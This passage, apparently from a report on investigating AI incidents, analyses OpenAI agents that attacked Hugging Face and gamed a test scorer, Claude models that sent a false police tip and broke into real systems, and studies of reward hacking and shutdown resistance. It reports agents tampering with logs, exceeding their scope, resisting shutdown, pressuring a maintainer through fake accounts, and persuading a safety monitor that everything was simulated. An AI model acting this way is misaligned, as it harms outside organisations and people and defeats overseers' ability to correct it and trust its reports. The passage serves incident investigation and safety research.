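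The wording of a question can also affect the answer. "Why did you ignore the freeze?" implies that the agent knew about the freeze, and an agreeable model is likely to accept that. Training on users' approval, as in the GPT-4o case, can add to this problem by making a model more likely to tell an angry customer what he already seems to believe.

An agent's confession can still be useful if reviewers treat it as a secondhand summary of the records. The Replit agent named an action, a trigger and an instruction, and an engineer could look for all three in the logs. Reviewers could also check its statement about restoring the data, which Lemkin showed was wrong.

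### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine what the agents had done and written. Two worked for METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and the third was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and to about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought.

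The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a practice target through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. By mistake, some of the tasks were impossible.

About 1,200 of the agents communicated on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of those went on to attack Hugging Face, whose systems were outside their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the main motive was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents with impossible tasks could trick it into passing them.

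Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in, according to Wijk and colleagues. The agents' reasoning showed that they realised the activity was out of scope and unethical. They joined because they judged that helping the group's research would be broadly useful, and because they tended to help other agents. Because they had recognised the problem but not acted on it, telling them more clearly that Hugging Face was out of bounds might have changed little.

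The 90% figure covers only agents that took part in the message board. It therefore measures how readily agents joined others that were already attacking, not the proportion of OpenAI's agents that would attack an outside company when working alone.

The agents' attempts to deceive the scorer are good evidence that they understood the intended goal. Early on, they had obtained a general way to produce the flags. But they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified weakness, so they worked hard to make their flags look legitimate. That effort makes sense only if the agents could tell the result their testers wanted from one that merely looked like it.

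The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check, and the flags would have been enough. So the agents seem to have understood the test's purpose rather well but misjudged how it worked. Reviewers should also look at what OpenAI asked the agents to do. If an agent given an impossible task could earn nothing by reporting this, the objective was wrong as well.

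### What limited the investigation

The transcripts were so long and numerous that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". The software they used to sort messages was especially bad at separating attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they combined the two categories. Their datasets also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity.

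The agents had altered some of the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, the record showed at least one command that differed from the one the agent had run. All the alterations they saw were small. When the agents reasoned about such tampering, their target was always the scorer rather than human investigators, but the altered records mislead human readers too.

Even an accurate record can be hard to interpret. Wijk and colleagues at first thought that the word "PHASEONE", which appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage of a joint project. On their third visit they learned that it usually meant a particular agent that had been assigning work to hundreds of others. A reviewer who stopped after the second visit would have missed some of the evidence of which agents were directing others.

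OpenAI also chose which dates the review covered, and the investigators did not examine OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned repairs, or earlier incidents from training. They could therefore explain much more about the agents than about the company. A CAST analyst would want to know who checked the tasks before launch, what feedback staff had while the attack was growing, and why the attack went on for days.

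### How independent were the investigators?

Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI, but they accepted free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000, for their analysis. A more serious objection is that the terms of access let OpenAI remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the scope and terms. OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators' private report had more than 100, and the published version paraphrases some of the rest.

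The investigators also had a reason to be lenient, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outside investigators. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that this affected judgement calls they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions.

The reviewers reply that they stand by their substantive conclusions, and that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. When they pointed out in a second draft that their data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of transcripts.

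The reply is fairly convincing about redaction, because the investigators had seen what OpenAI removed and could say whether it mattered. They could not give the same assurance about records they never saw. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had this problem with Robodebt, when he relied on two departments to choose his evidence. Wijk and colleagues did better, since they noticed gaps and got them filled, but they had to ask, whereas a royal commission can demand documents.

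Their report is nonetheless unflattering to OpenAI. It is strong evidence for the broad events, which left thousands of messages, but weaker evidence for any claim that depends on OpenAI having handed over every relevant record.

### What Claude took to be real

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviewed a set of less dramatic incidents itself. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four categories: running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data behind a fee or an access control, and getting round limits in Claude's own web tool. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, and withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

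According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the company found these cases by widening a search of records that it began in July. The search first covered mainly security tests that should have had no internet access. The company then extended it to tests that used live websites, to training, and to its staff's own use of Claude.

The most widely reported case involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July 2026 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, near the street named on the page. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving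 personal data, buying anything or submitting "anything destructive", but did not ban sending forms.

Anthropic had to judge whether the model had meant to mislead the police. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company interpreted the transcript as showing that the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive, but acknowledged that its view might change.

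It is plausible that the model did not understand that the page was real. The tip asked the police to get in touch, but the model left the name and contact details blank, as someone filling in a sample form might. This is weak evidence, because the instructions forbade the model to enter personal data, so it would have left those fields blank even if it had fully understood that the page was real. The tip also used a detail from the page, so the model had received the text that described a murder. The records suggest that the model failed to recognise that its words would reach real investigators, and that its instructions should have prohibited sending forms but did not.

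In another case, the same model was told to fill in a form and stop before the final submission, but it submitted the form several times. Anthropic's explanation is that the model expected another confirmation page. This is easier to check, because it depends on whether the model had seen evidence that the button would submit the form immediately. It also matters whether the submissions came from one run or several, because after the first submission in a run, the model would probably have seen a page showing that the form had been sent.

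An unreleased research model strayed further from its task. It was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one. In this case, what the model took to be real may be the wrong thing to investigate. *Anthropic рассказала как ИИ-агент отправлял ложные доносы в полицию* (2026) reports that Anthropic connects the cases to a wider tendency. When a task is impossible or a tool is broken, the model may look for a workaround instead of stopping to report the problem. The agents given impossible ExploitGym tasks did much the same.

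Anthropic also cautions that a model's explanations can't reliably establish its motives. It had reason to be wary because its assessment of earlier security-test incidents had found in September that Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet.

Philadelphia's police called Anthropic's delay in telling them about the tip unacceptable, even though the tip had gone to spam and never reached homicide investigators, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026). Anthropic had the transcript all along but did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on 7 October.

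Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it is satisfied with its safeguards. It also tested new automatic blocks on the incidents it had found, and they stopped every one. Like Uber's test of its revised software on the Tempe crash, this test shows that the fix works on known cases but gives little evidence of how it would handle kinds of forms or websites that Anthropic hasn't yet encountered.

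### What logs, chain of thought and self-explanation can establish

Logs are the best evidence of what a system received and did, and in what order. They can establish whether information was missing if they include the model's full input, not only the user's messages. They are much less useful for determining whether the system failed to recognise a fact or recognised it and acted against it.

A log is also less reliable if the agent can edit it, so reviewers need to check it against records the agent can't reach. Another organisation's records are especially useful for this. In Philadelphia, the police had their own copy of the tip and a record of when it arrived, so nobody had to rely on Anthropic's transcript for either. Hugging Face's server records could serve the same purpose in a review of the attack on the company.

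An agent's chain of thought is more valuable evidence of what it recognized than a later confession, because the agent writes it before acting. If an agent writes that a target is out of scope and then attacks it, those words were part of its input when it chose the attack, so a reviewer can reasonably conclude that the information was available to the model in a usable form. But a model that never mentions the scope may still have registered it.

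The reasons a model gives in its chain of thought are less reliable evidence than the facts it mentions. An agent that writes "this will help the others" might have joined the attack even without that reason. Many agents gave the same reason, but this is weaker evidence than it would normally be, because they had been reading one another's messages and may have picked up the reason along with the plan.

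After-the-fact explanations are the weakest of the three as evidence of why a system acted. Reviewers can make them somewhat more informative by asking several times in fresh copies of the conversation and varying what the question assumes. If the Replit agent had blamed panic when Lemkin asked why it ignored the freeze, but a misread database when he asked only what had happened, he would have had good reason to discount both answers. Consistent answers would be a better lead, but the model could still be repeating the most plausible story about the transcript.

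## Re-running an incident with changed evidence or instructions

If reviewers have a complete record of what a language model received, they can re-run an incident from a chosen point with one fact changed. This is called resampling. If a mistaken belief caused the failure, correcting that belief should change the model's action.

Suppose the heater retailer's refund system had been a language model. Reviewers could take a claim it refused in January, add a line stating that the heater was under a safety recall, and run the model again. A model's output varies from run to run, so they would repeat this many times and compare the share of refusals with and without the line. They would also have to check whether the line had registered, for instance by reading what the model wrote about the recall. The two measurements together allow four results:

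| Does the model acknowledge the added fact? | Does its action change? | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The action depended on the fact, which the model had lacked or failed to recognise. |
| Yes | No | The model recognised the fact but did not act on it, or its acknowledgement was only words. |
| No | No | The edit was too weak to test anything. |
| No | Yes | The edit worked in some other way, perhaps because the model read it as an instruction. |

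### Two earlier tests, from 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) describes models that gamed their tests. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to make a program run faster. It found the answer that the scoring code had already worked out, returned that, and interfered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether behaviour like this matched the user's intentions, and it said no every time.

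o3's answers to METR's question make it hard to argue that the model couldn't tell cheating from what the user wanted. They don't show that it made this distinction while it was working, because the question raised the subject.

Later work looked for the cause in training. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that Anthropic deliberately trained on 80 sets of tasks in which cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. Before that training, it did not misbehave to the same degree. If cheating is a learned habit, explaining the user's intentions more clearly may not be enough to stop it.

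Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. It asked them both to complete the problems and to allow the shutdown, without saying which mattered more. Some models disabled the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether the ambiguous instructions could explain this behaviour instead. They added an instruction that the shutdown took priority even if it left problems unsolved, and the models they tested then complied.

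Palisade's follow-up paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), tested more models with clearer instructions. Some still interfered with the shutdown despite an explicit instruction not to, in one case 97% of the time. Ambiguity was therefore a good explanation for the models and wording that Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested, but it did not explain every case.

### How Anthropic changed its account

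Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reported that three Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. The exercises were similar to ExploitGym and had fictional targets. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

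- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system, then stopped when it recognised a real company.

In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents to the models' false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise. It said they believed this "arguably reasonably", given what it had told them. The company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how reliably a model acts as people intend).

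By the end of August, Anthropic was less sure. It suspected the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and said it was still working out to what extent the models had known the systems were real.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation. The company wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed", because it had relied only on what the model said it believed. It now identified biased reasoning about the evidence and recklessness in pursuing the task as the two faults. It also disclosed a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which it had not yet studied as closely.

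Anthropic commissioned METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks and with wide access to transcripts and staff, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. METR appears not to have published its findings by late November 2026, so the detailed findings about these incidents still come from Anthropic, which made the models. Two METR reports from that autumn cover other subjects. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal Anthropic document. For the other report, METR measured how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, as The Indian Express describes in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

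### Judging each piece of evidence in isolation

Anthropic first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed each tool output from the incident to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the record. The fresh copies classified 79% of the outputs as evidence of a real system.

During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly labelled incoming evidence as real for only three of its actions, or about 1%. For another 27%, it did not address whether the evidence was real, and for the remaining 72% it described the evidence as part of the simulation. For example, when security scanners installed the model's package, it treated them as scripted actors in the exercise.

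The percentages aren't fully comparable, because Anthropic asked the fresh copies whether each output was real, and nobody had asked the original model. But the cases where the original model didn't say can't explain most of the difference, because when it did say, it called the evidence simulated more than 60 times as often as it called it real.

A more serious problem is that context can properly change what evidence means. An actor who sees a police car on a film set is right to interpret it differently from someone who sees one in the street. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5 in an exercise and falsely told it that it had no internet access, and designers of such exercises often add realistic details. The 79% therefore shows that the model could recognise the signs, but not how much weight it should have given them against Anthropic's statement, so it isn't the share of outputs that a careful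 model would have called real.

The research model allows a fairer comparison because it spent part of its run testing whether the internet was real. In its reasoning during that period, the model counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real system, whereas fresh copies counted 66%. When Anthropic replayed the period, the model concluded 75% of the time that it was in a simulation, so the original mistake was not a rare accident.

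### Stopping the record to ask a question

Reviewers can also cut off a transcript at some point, insert a question from a human, and sample the model's answers. Anthropic did this throughout the Mythos 5 transcript, asking whether the model's actions might affect real systems.

Shortly after the model committed to publishing the package, about 88% of its answers acknowledged a possible real-world effect. By action 250 of 1,881, the share had fallen to about 15%, and it was close to zero when the model published the package, even though evidence that the systems were real had been accumulating. If a reviewer had asked at only one of these points, their conclusion about whether the model knew the risk could have depended on which point they chose.

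The share of answers acknowledging harm also rose, from 13% to 27%, when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. If the model admitted some risk, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and it stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1 or 2% when asked to justify continuing, although it had received no new evidence.

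Some of Anthropic's questions were leading. Anthropic told the research model that it had explained away signs that the situation was real, then asked whether this was biased, and the model at least partly agreed every time. The question doesn't always lead to a concession, however. Mythos 5 admitted bias only about 23% of the time when Anthropic questioned it about its own transcript. A useful check would be to make the same accusation against a model that had weighed the evidence well and see how often it admitted bias anyway.

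Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That reason is rather weak here, because the company got its July explanation wrong by relying on the model's written reasoning, and its own experiments showed that the model's answers changed with when and how the question was asked.

### Changing the record and letting the model continue

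Anthropic then edited the Mythos 5 record at two early points. At action 58 the model was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to its plan. The researchers added details that made the surrounding systems look more real or more simulated. They then let the model continue for five turns, with another Claude model making up the responses it received.

At action 67, adding signs that the target was a real system raised the share of re-runs in which the model noted that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the added evidence. At action 58, it did so in roughly 74 to 89% of re-runs, and the evidence again made no clear difference.

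Anthropic concludes that awareness of possible harm was not enough to deter the model. This is plausible, but the added evidence may have changed the model's wording more than its belief. In one re-run, the model described its target as either real or a very complete simulation, and proceeded. When Anthropic asked directly about real-world effects after these re-runs, the model acknowledged them in 17% of answers when the re-run had included signs that the situation was real and 10% when it hadn't, with overlapping margins of error. If the model still thought it was probably in a simulation, the experiment hadn't corrected the belief it was meant to test.

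The result changed when Anthropic made a stronger edit, inserting a line stating outright that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model never published the package by its original route in these re-runs, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Reviewers would expect this if the original plan had depended on a mistaken belief that the system was a replica.

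Real systems don't normally include a statement that they are not replicas, so the model may have read the inserted line as a hint from its testers to stop. The line would then have changed what the model thought people wanted from it, as well as where it thought it was.

Together, the results suggest that Mythos 5 failed to recognise what much of the evidence meant and was willing to act before settling whether it was in a simulation. That willingness matters even if the model sincerely thought it was in one. An engineer who believes there is a one-in-ten chance that a switch controls a real power station should not flip it to find out.

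### Reminding the model of its scope

In another experiment, Anthropic changed the instructions by inserting a user message close to the points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. The message stated that only the systems named in the task were in scope.

| Position of the reminder | Re-runs in which the model stopped |
|---|---|
| Immediately before the next action | 90% |
| One turn earlier | 55% |
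| Two turns earlier | 45% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model's own recent activity overrides the instruction. Alternatively, the model might give less weight to older text. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could follow the reminder with three turns of harmless work and see whether the model still stopped.

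When the reminder came last, the model stopped nine times out of ten. In the re-runs with an earlier reminder, the record shows the model reading the instruction and then breaking it for up to three turns, which would rarely have happened if the reminder had been there from the start. The 40% figure therefore applies to a model whose record already shows it disobeying. It shouldn't be read as the chance that a scope statement would have prevented the incident.

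The experiment still gives good reason to think the missing scope mattered. Anthropic now advises the organisations that test its models to state what is in and out of scope in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions. If someone has left a connection open, "You should not access the internet" is still a clear limit, but "You do not have internet access" is false, and the model has to work out what to make of that. A later Anthropic test also supports stating limits clearly. In deliberately weakened environments, models made fewer attempts to exceed their limits when the rules were explicit, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

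### Opus 4.7 and the question of permission

Opus 4.7 was instead wrong about whether it had permission. In its reasoning, it described the website it attacked as real and the people in the site's records as real users. In answers sampled during the attack, it said the company was real 89% of the time, but it also said it was authorised to access the system 75% of the time. It usually guessed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers of the exercise.

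Correcting the wrong belief should therefore do nothing in this case, and correcting the right one should do a lot. Anthropic tested both:

- On the original record, the model accessed the company's system in about 69% of re-runs.
- With a registration record showing that the business had existed for years, it did so in about 67%.
- With a notice on the company's system stating that access was not permitted, it did so in about 23%, and in nearly all of those it only read information.
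- With a firm message from the operator prohibiting access, it never did so.

The notice is the most informative of these edits because a real company might display one. The operator's message mainly tests whether the model obeys a direct order. Together, the two edits suggest that Opus 4.7 acted on a mistaken belief about permission and would usually have stopped if anything had contradicted that belief.

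The model questioned who owned the system or whether it had permission in only 1.5% of re-runs. When Anthropic asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorisation did not cover one.

The prompt never defined the scope, so the model lacked some information, but it also overlooked information it already had. A system's being reachable and having a familiar name is poor evidence of permission to use it. Defining the scope in the prompt would supply the missing information, while training a model to ask about permission would address its failure to check.

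In the re-runs, Opus 4.7 responded to modest evidence that it was doing something wrong, while Mythos 5 mostly did not. This reversed the ranking a reviewer might have made in July from the transcripts alone, with Opus 4.7 as the worst of the three models. Anthropic's July post had singled it out as the only model that continued after learning it was probably in a real environment.

### A model that stopped, and how often it would stop again

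In July, Anthropic was cautiously encouraged that its most recent model, a research model, had stopped by itself when it recognised a real company. In September, Anthropic re-ran the model from that same moment, letting it take up to ten actions each time, and it backed off in only 5.5% of re-runs.

How bad this is depends on whether the model's decisions are independent. If each run had a separate 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, about half would have stopped after 120 actions and nine in ten after 400. If instead the model was disposed to continue in most runs whatever happened, those runs might never stop. Anthropic says it doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

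The model rarely stopped, but when it did, its decision depended on the evidence. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. The second edit is very strong because it gives the model a conclusion it would otherwise have to reach itself.

Letting the model end the task was also effective. In the original incident, its target had shut down, so it could not complete the exercise as intended. Anthropic edited the instructions to let the model end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When Anthropic re-ran the incident from the point where the model found its target gone, the model gave up within four turns every time.

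In the fourth incident, the early Opus 4.6 model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command to do so was broken. A reviewer who looked only for mistaken beliefs would miss that both models had reason to think their task was impossible and that neither had a working way to report it.

### Reading internal activations

Anthropic's last method is to look for differences between what a model writes and its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. One tool translates activations into a paragraph of plain language. Another measures how similar the activations are to those that typically come before a particular word.

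Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of them (19%), the translated activations contained a signal that the environment was real, but the surrounding text did not. The second tool found patterns associated with words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences that described the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar control sentences.

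These results could mean that the model had doubts it did not write down. But the translation tool can produce fabricated details, and the difference between 11.6% and 8.2% is small. Anthropic regards the findings as inconclusive on their own.

Detecting an excuse is harder still. In 103 of 2,430 answers that called the model's actions harmless, the translated activations repeatedly referred to rationalising or building a justification. Anthropic points out that the model was arguing for continuing in those answers, so the tool may only have described the text. The research model offers a slightly better comparison. Similar signals appeared in 10 of the 210 answers in which it continued with its task after saying it would not attack a real target, and Anthropic found no reliable signal when it accepted that its targets were real and stopped.

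Even a perfect reading of a model's activations would not establish that the model used the signal found there, a problem Basu and colleagues met in their medical test. Activation readings are most useful for suggesting which edit to try next. If they indicate doubt at a certain action, reviewers can resample from that point.

### A second incident, with two sets of investigators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, had a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July 2026. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access. It ran one security challenge 122 times across several models and found unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. In the most serious case, it submitted harmful code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept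 the code.

Axios reported that AISI did not know in August when Mythos 5 had understood that it was acting in the real world (*Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues built simulated versions of the test (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They gave the model a standard summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would cause harm (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*).

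Järviniemi and colleagues repeatedly edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall. This is stronger evidence of recklessness than the ambiguous signs of reality in Anthropic's case, because the edited summary stated outright that the target was real. They also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

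Reports that the model admitted the harm and then attacked may still overstate what happened. If the researchers either asked a copy of the model the question or let it continue, but not both, the admission and the attack came from separate copies working from the same summary, and the copy that attacked had not just written that it would hurt someone. The model could evidently recognise the harm when asked, but it may not have raised the question unprompted. METR's questioning of o3 in 2025 left the same uncertainty.

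Starting from a summary may also have changed the model's behaviour. In the incident Anthropic investigated, Mythos 5's record twice grew too long and was replaced with a summary. The share of answers acknowledging real-world effects fell after the first summary and jumped from near zero to about 40% after the second. So replacing a record with a summary can shift a model's stated beliefs, but the direction is uncertain.

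In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic re-ran the record of the incident from a particular point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of re-runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The contrast suggests that the situation alone did not produce the attack. However, AISI found similar problems in models from several companies in its simulations, so a reviewer shouldn't treat Mythos 5 as unique.

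### Where the inference can fail

A re-run begins in the middle of an incident, after the model has already made choices. Mythos 5 may have continued partly because its record showed it was already committed. This problem is worse when reviewers put a different model into the record, since the new model inherits actions it might never have taken. Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time in the Mythos 5 record but almost never in the research model's record. Neither rate reliably measures how Opus 5 would behave if it had run the task from the start.

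A thousand samples from action 67 can measure that moment very precisely but reveal little about the other 1,800 actions, let alone about a different exercise. Anthropic notes that answers sampled from the same action are highly correlated, so collecting more of them adds little information.

Anthropic ran the exercise from scratch in a simulated environment so that the models would not inherit earlier actions. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model treated the situation as fake in some way.

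Reviewers wanted to know how the model behaves when it wrongly believes that a real system is simulated. They tested it in a simulation, where that belief was true, which is a basic problem with the method. Clues such as unnatural messages from supposed humans could have made the belief reasonable. The software that ran the exercise was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so 82% is probably higher than a fixed environment would produce.

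Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in simulations as important evidence even when the model writes that it is being tested. This warning seems right, since both July incidents involved models that wrote that real systems were simulated. But it doesn't follow that the rates of bad behaviour in simulations are good estimates of the rates elsewhere.

Re-runs are becoming harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 and its more widely available version, Fable 5.2, expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than other recent Claude models did. A lower rate of harm in a re-run could therefore reflect better judgement or a better ability to spot re-runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to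 Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement in newer models.

AI graders are another source of error. Anthropic used language models to classify most of the outputs because there were too many for people to read. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage, because a grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient affects both sides of a comparison.

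Re-running an incident shows how an edit changed the model's behavior only if the edit doesn't also influence the grader. When Anthropic tested one of its language-model monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The model's repeated claims that everything was simulated had persuaded the monitor too. Reviewers who use AI graders should therefore have people check a random sample from each condition, and should grade actions separately from the accompanying reasoning.

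### Changing the training instead of the record

Resampling can identify what a model responded to, but not why it had that tendency. To investigate the cause, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and continued training it on a wider set of tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It then compared this model with the midway version and the finished Mythos 5 on scenarios that tend to produce biased reasoning, scored from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The average scores were about 5.2 for the midway version, 4.1 for the finished model and 2.8 for the model trained on the wider set of tasks.

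The experiment led back to an earlier choice Anthropic made between two trained versions of Mythos 5. Training for one included early tasks of this kind, but the company worried that they made the model lazy. Training for the other left them out and penalised unnecessary clarifying questions. Staff found the second version much more usable, and Anthropic chose it even though it did slightly worse on alignment tests. The difference was within the variation the company had seen before.

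Anthropic now says that leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. It did not identify a single root cause. The two original versions differed in more than one way, so comparing them can't show how much each change mattered. The company also doesn't report testing whether the penalty on questions made the model less inclined to check what it was allowed to do.

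## How often such gaps appear across many failures and tests

A review can explain one failure thoroughly without showing how common its cause is. A company choosing between clearer instructions, better data and more training for its agents would want to know how often each of the four findings occurs. Researchers have studied this by examining collections of incidents and failed test runs, and by deliberately removing information from instructions to see whether agents notice.

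### Labelling causes from news reports

The AI Incident Database relies heavily on press reports, which rarely explain how a system worked. Pittaras and McGregor (2023), in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, or GMF, to help experts infer technical causes from the little that such reports contain. Annotators start with what reporters usually know and work towards what they usually don't:

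1. They label the system's goal, such as translation or face recognition.
2. They look up other incidents with the same goal to see what technology those systems used.
3. They combine this with the reports and their own expertise to label the likely technology.
4. They look up incidents that share the technology as well, and label the likely causes of the failure.

In one example, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". The software's goal was obviously translation. According to press reports, Facebook was switching to neural networks, and the many dialects of Arabic often caused mistakes. After reviewing two similar incidents, the annotators labelled the causes as limited training data and distributional bias, a skew in the data a system learns from.

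Annotators mark a label "known" if they are almost certain of it and "potential" if they think it probable. They attach the passage that supports the label and can add comments, so anyone who disagrees can see how they reached it. In the first 41 incidents that experts labelled, about 12% of the database at the time, 51% of the labels were "potential". The share was probably higher for causes alone, because the figure includes labels for goals, which annotators nearly always know.

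The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page gives counts for the most common causes:

| Certainty | Most common causes, with number of incidents |
|---|---|
| Known | Generalization failure (68), unsafe exposure or access (47), lack of transparency (42), distributional bias (39), misinformation generation hazard (36) |
| Potential | Limited dataset (26), distributional bias (25), generalization failure (24), incomplete data attribute capture (20), underfitting (15) |

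None of these labels describes a wrong objective. The closest to a failure to recognise context is generalization failure, in which a system handles its training examples but not new situations. Judging by its name, "incomplete data attribute capture" covers some cases of missing information. GMF's "goals" don't identify wrong objectives either, because they are types of task, such as autonomous driving (37 incidents), not what people wanted from the task. An annotator could label the care algorithm's task and its biased data without recording that its makers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

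GMF also covers only technical causes, although Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives, including human factors and governance. A reviewer of the Facebook case would want to know whether anyone who read Arabic had looked at the post before the arrest, but GMF doesn't cover that question.

Checking how colleagues labeled similar failures helps annotators most, but it also makes the counts harder to trust. If an annotator sees that colleagues blamed earlier translation failures on biased data and labels a new case the same way, the count rises without much new evidence. The counts also aren't shares of all incidents, because annotators assigned an average of nearly four causes to each of the first 41 incidents, and Sidhu and colleagues report that nobody has applied any of the database's taxonomies to all of it.

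Researchers at MIT classify the same reports much faster by using a language model. An undated version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* tagged 51% of reported incidents as intentionally caused. The most common purpose of the systems involved was making deepfake videos. A deepfake tool that helps a fraudster is doing what its user wants, so a large part of the database has little to do with misunderstood goals.

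### Agents that acted against their users' intentions

METR keeps a more specialised collection. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It had 44 entries in mid-2026, the number that The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* also gives. METR scores each incident on two scales, which METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) explains with examples:

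- **Overreach** is how far the agent knowingly went beyond the scope its user intended, for instance by breaking out of a test environment or using resources it was not meant to have.
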